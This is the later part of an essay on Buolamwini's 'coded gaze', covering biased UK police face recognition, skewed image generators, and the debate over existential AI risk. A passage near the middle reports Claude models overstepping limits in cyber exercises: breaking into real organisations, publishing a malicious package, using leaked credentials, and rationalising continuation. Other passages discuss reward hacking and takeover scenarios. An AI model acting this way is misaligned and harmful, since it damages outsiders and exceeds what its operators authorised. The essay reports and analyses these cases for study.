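| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
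| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people as a whole is 5.5%, which hides the difference between Black women and Black men, just as results for gender or skin type alone hid differences in Gender Shades. The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who resembles the person in the police's picture, usually someone from the same group.

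The laboratory also found that who the police search for can affect the results more than the algorithm's bias does. When it weighted the searches to match arrest figures and used a threshold of 0.70, white men were the largest group among the top false matches, at 29%. Black women were 9%, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests. The real database doesn't hold equal numbers from each group, so these shares would differ in practice.

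### Who chose the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The Home Office would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but its *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the system found over 99% of the correct people at the operational setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

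This is stronger evidence about priorities than anything in Gender Shades, because the people in charge knew about the gap, had a remedy and put leads first. But they were customers rather than programmers, so defining the coded gaze as belonging to "those who create code" would leave them out, while Buolamwini's version about the power to shape technology includes them. The forces' complaint was also reasonable up to a point. A higher threshold discards correct matches along with false ones, especially with blurred security camera stills, and nobody has published how many of the lost leads were good. Essex Police weighed the risk differently and paused its use of live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO complained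 in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias in the national database only in late November 2025.

The industry responds that the tested software dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The laboratory's test of the planned replacement, made by Idemia, supports the general point that newer software can perform better. On the same photographs, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the software identified everyone correctly and made no false matches at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. Gaps between groups returned outside that range. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, the software identified 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. Most of the photographs were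 sharp and well posed, so the perfect score shows how the software can perform on good pictures.

Police pictures are often worse. In November 2026, the inspectorate of constabulary found that officers had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces in them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had relied on trained staff to catch false matches, but some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead and not evidence. British forces ran 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's account of the inspection. As of November 2025, they had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national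 database, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. Shortly before the inspectors' report came out, the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The industry's claim therefore holds for the best software under good conditions, but not for the software British police were still using years after better versions existed. A buyer's decision not to upgrade is as much a part of the coded gaze as a developer's choice of training data.

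### Faces that belong to nobody

Buolamwini also applies the idea to image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts rather than identifying real people. In interviews about her book, she cited a Bloomberg investigation of Stable Diffusion in which about 3% of the pictures of a "judge" showed women, while 34% of US judges were women.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested prompts that did not give even an occupation: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 400 times on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in January 2026, and used software to classify the 3,200 pictures. The software labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as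 men. GPT's gender results depended heavily on the wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

Balestri measured skin tone separately, after correcting the pictures for lighting. About 15% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 0.3% of those in GPT's had Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, the range that Gender Shades called "darker". These figures fit badly with the race labels. The software labelled 38 of GPT's people as Black, but only about four of GPT's 1,600 pictures fell in the darker range, so at least 34 of the people labelled Black were measured as having lighter skin. Gemini produced many more darker faces, and the software labelled none of them Black. Balestri treats the labels as rough proxies and warns that makeup and lighting can shift the skin measurements. The audit also relies on automatic gender classification, the kind of software in which Gender Shades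 found bias. Errors of this kind make the exact shares doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for a majority as large as 96%.

Unequal error rates and skewed pictures are different phenomena, even if they share causes. An error rate requires a right answer, such as that Winfrey is a woman or that Williams was not the man in the video. Generated pictures of judges can be compared with the actual makeup of the profession, but there is no such baseline for "a person". A generator could reflect the world's population or that of the user's country, and someone has to choose. The harm is also different, because a skewed set of pictures misidentifies nobody but may influence what millions of users think a typical person looks like. Skewed pictures are more like the shortage of darker faces in the IJB-A benchmark, because both problems concern who appears at all. They could cause a similar shortage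 in training data if developers trained face recognition on generated faces.

As a claim about makers' priorities, the coded gaze may still fit generators better than classifiers, because companies deliberately adjust what generators show. The opposite gender defaults suggest that the two companies made different choices, and Balestri speculates that Google overcorrected for male-dominated training data, though the study can't establish this from pictures alone. Clearer evidence came in February 2024, when Google stopped Gemini from generating people after it had produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where that made no sense. The result reflected its makers' preferences, but not prejudice against the people depicted.

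## Buolamwini's argument about existential risk, and the replies

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Unmasking AI* came out that October, and in it Buolamwini disputes this order of priorities. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an excerpt from the book that ran in MIT Technology Review, Buolamwini makes four claims about it:

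- AI systems that do harm today are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real".
- People who play down present harms by ranking extinction above them divert money and lawmakers' attention.
- Companies that say their products could end humanity could show they mean it by not releasing them.
- The x-risk she thinks of is the risk of being excoded, which already happens to people.

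Her examples of the excoded include a patient denied care by a hospital's triage software and a tenant denied housing by a screening algorithm. She writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly" and borrows the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the harm institutions do by keeping people from meeting basic needs.

Buolamwini does not oppose preventing fatal AI systems, and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long sought. But she rejects the idea that AI systems by themselves threaten humanity as superintelligent agents, meaning systems far more capable than people.

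### Real, but how large?

Comparing two dangers requires knowing how likely each is and how much harm it would do, and showing that a harm is already happening establishes only the first. Suppose present AI systems kill 100,000 people a year (an invented figure). Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so the expected deaths would be equal if its yearly probability were one in 80,000. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher than that can accept everything Buolamwini writes about present harms and still consider extinction the greater danger. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial that called for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", defends the general principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

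Buolamwini has two good answers. A count of expected deaths leaves out who bears the harm, and she cares about burdens that fall mostly on people who are already badly off. The calculation also favors the largest catastrophe anyone can imagine, since nobody can check a probability of one in 80,000 against past events. But this second answer is weaker if the probability isn't tiny.

Paul Christiano thinks the risk is far from tiny. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later, he gave a series of lectures in Toronto. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition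 of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

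That definition doesn't require an AI system to be sentient, so Buolamwini's word misdescribes the position she argues against. Christiano's figure is one expert's judgement, and a reader may reject it. But a reader who gives it even a small fraction of the weight he does can't dismiss the danger merely because it hasn't happened.

### How far "hypothetical" still fits

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts set a fictional scenario, asked the model to retrieve a secret from a target machine and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

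In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise covered it.

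Anthropic had earlier described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now attributes them to "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to "recklessness" in pursuing a task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well these rates apply to real settings.

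Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in these break-ins, so they were not small takeovers. Nothing suggests that people could not have shut the models down, though Anthropic found the break-ins only by searching old transcripts. Extinction and loss of control over the future are still hypothetical, but capable models have now done serious damage that nobody asked for. Buolamwini's rule is to put demonstrated harms first, and by that rule at least some of the research that people worried about x-risk want now qualifies for priority.

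### Does talk of extinction distract?

Buolamwini objects to "minimizing existing AI harms", so her criticism doesn't apply to people who worry about both kinds of danger. Other critics make a broader claim, that attention to extinction in itself distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

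Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about existential risks, present harms such as bias, or benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read none. Across the experiments, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how much such harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, which had more participants, showed no fall. In that experiment, participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

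This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't crowd out other worries, at least in the minutes after people read them. It bears less on Buolamwini's claim, which was about resources and legislation, because a participant can raise one rating without lowering another, while a government has limited money to divide between risks.

The evidence about institutions is much thinner. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, wrote that big AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current products. They also noted that Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large models that underlie products like ChatGPT. Both facts fit Buolamwini's claim, but neither shows that fear of extinction caused the cuts, and technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff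 at the time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem with critics who blame talk of extinction for hype and investment in AI, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear.

Some politicians also continued to raise present harms. In a speech timed to coincide with Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". In any case, a speech is poor evidence about budgets. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. The evidence therefore weighs against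 the claim that existential risk distracts the public, while its claimed effect on funding and law remains unproven.

### Could the companies stop?

In November 2026, Anthropic went some way towards what Buolamwini had asked for. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

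The delay shows that a company can hold back before anything forces it to, as Amazon did with its résumé tool. But delaying training by six weeks is a much smaller step than refusing to release a product. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not take the lead, that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

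A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put numbers on this reasoning. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If it alone quit, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%, so a company could sincerely fear its product and still keep building it. This answers Buolamwini's suggestion that continuing shows a lack of commitment, but only if the company really is safer than its rivals and its departure wouldn't slow them down. The company has an obvious interest in believing both. The history of face recognition supports the worry about rivals, because NEC and Rank One kept selling to police after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had stopped. But Amodei's strategy assumes that competitors copy responsible practices, and if they do, restraint by one company should have some effect on the others.

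Outsiders also have trouble telling what the delay cost. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break between training runs.

The people who most fear extinction are often closer to Buolamwini than to Amodei on this point. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. According to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

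### Can exclusion be an existential risk?

Using "x-risk" to mean the risk of being excoded changes the term's meaning, so it can't refute people who use the term in its usual sense. A person who is refused a transplant because of an algorithm may die, but that doesn't threaten humanity's survival. Buolamwini's redefinition is better understood as a moral claim that people's suffering should count as urgent even when the survival of the species isn't at stake.

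The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two more literally. She distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller AI harms gradually weaken societies until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing AI could magnify other existential risks.

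The argument works better for some present harms than for others. Misinformation could plausibly weaken a government's response to a pandemic, but it is hard to see how a biased gender classifier could lead to the collapse of civilisation. Relying on the argument also has a drawback, because it makes harm to the excoded important as a step towards something worse, whereas Buolamwini considers that harm important in itself.

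### Whose intentions?

The usual response to the risk of takeover is research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. According to the summary of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), Buolamwini challenged the assumptions of technology leaders who advocate alignment. Her idea of the coded gaze raises the separate question of whose intentions count.

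Whether a system is aligned is a separate question from who chose its goals. When British police chiefs lowered the threshold on their face recognition software, it produced more leads, as they intended. The software was aligned with its users, but the people it wrongly flagged had no say. A benefits system whose goals claimants helped to choose would still be misaligned if it learned to close cases quickly without resolving them. Better alignment could even strengthen the coded gaze, since a system that follows instructions more closely gives more power to whoever issues them.

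The two ideas overlap when a score is a poor measure of the real goal. Overall accuracy hid the errors that face analysis made on darker-skinned women, and alignment researchers worry about "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a medical case with features of both. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the tool relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The guidelines for lung cancer later changed because of a new drug, based on a trial that included only four lung cancer patients, but Watson's recommendations did not change. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough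 to use it on patients.

Still, reward hacking differs from a skewed benchmark. A face detector is not rewarded for missing dark faces, and its developers fail to notice that it does. A model that exploits a loophole in its scoring earns more reward, so training reinforces the behavior. Testing on a more representative set of people fixes the first problem, but a more capable model may find new loopholes in a better test.

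The coded gaze is also limited here because it directs attention to what makers wanted or neglected, so it gives no reason to expect behaviour that no maker wanted. Anthropic's choices explain part of the Mythos 5 incident, because the company ran the test without its usual safeguards and relied on an outside partner's faulty setup. They don't explain why the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single one. Replying that the company chose to build the model at all would rely on the unfalsifiable version of the idea.

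### Joining the two fields

Raji, who worked with Buolamwini on the second face analysis audit, and Roel Dobbe have tried to bring Buolamwini's kind of question into AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind and the system produced harmful, unexpected results. Raji and Dobbe object that this definition assumes the designer meant well and leaves out the organisation around the system.

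Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The same analysis fits the 2026 break-ins fairly well. In both cases, a company tested an unreliable system where it could harm outsiders, and a safeguard that existed on paper did not work.

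Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, 2023) that purely technical work can't limit the current or potential dangers of advanced AI. They call for a "sociotechnical" approach that studies systems together with the institutions that use them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field should cover all harms from AI, including bias, and judge each effort on its merits.

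Some people think the wider definition confuses matters. The investor Mike Solana complained to Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing the end of civilisation has nothing to do with how many women in headscarves an image generator shows. He is right that the problems need different tests, since an audit of generated faces can't show whether a model will hack into a company. But needing separate tests doesn't rule out using the same institutions, auditors or laws to deal with both.

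Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have so far had little to do with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, half from two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. A language model scored how seriously each paper dealt with the other field, and 95.4% came out as "disengaged". Only 59 papers brought the fields' concerns together in any depth. Just 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, though this was over four times the share of safety papers that did so. Public quarrels thus give a misleading picture of the research, in which papers ignore the other field much more often than they attack it.

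The 95.4% figure warrants some caution. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their scores, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check. Many papers also had no particular reason to discuss the other field.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations between co-authors stayed within one field, either safety or ethics. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would give about half. However, they also found that 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record across the two fields. The percentages they report for safety, for ethics and overall fit together exactly if the calculation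 had only two groups, so it seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each to one field. The fields may therefore be less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think researchers on the two sides could best work together on what a test can establish about an AI system, a question both sides already ask. Gender Shades raised that question about accuracy scores. The 2026 break-ins raised it again, because Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the company later found in Mythos 5.
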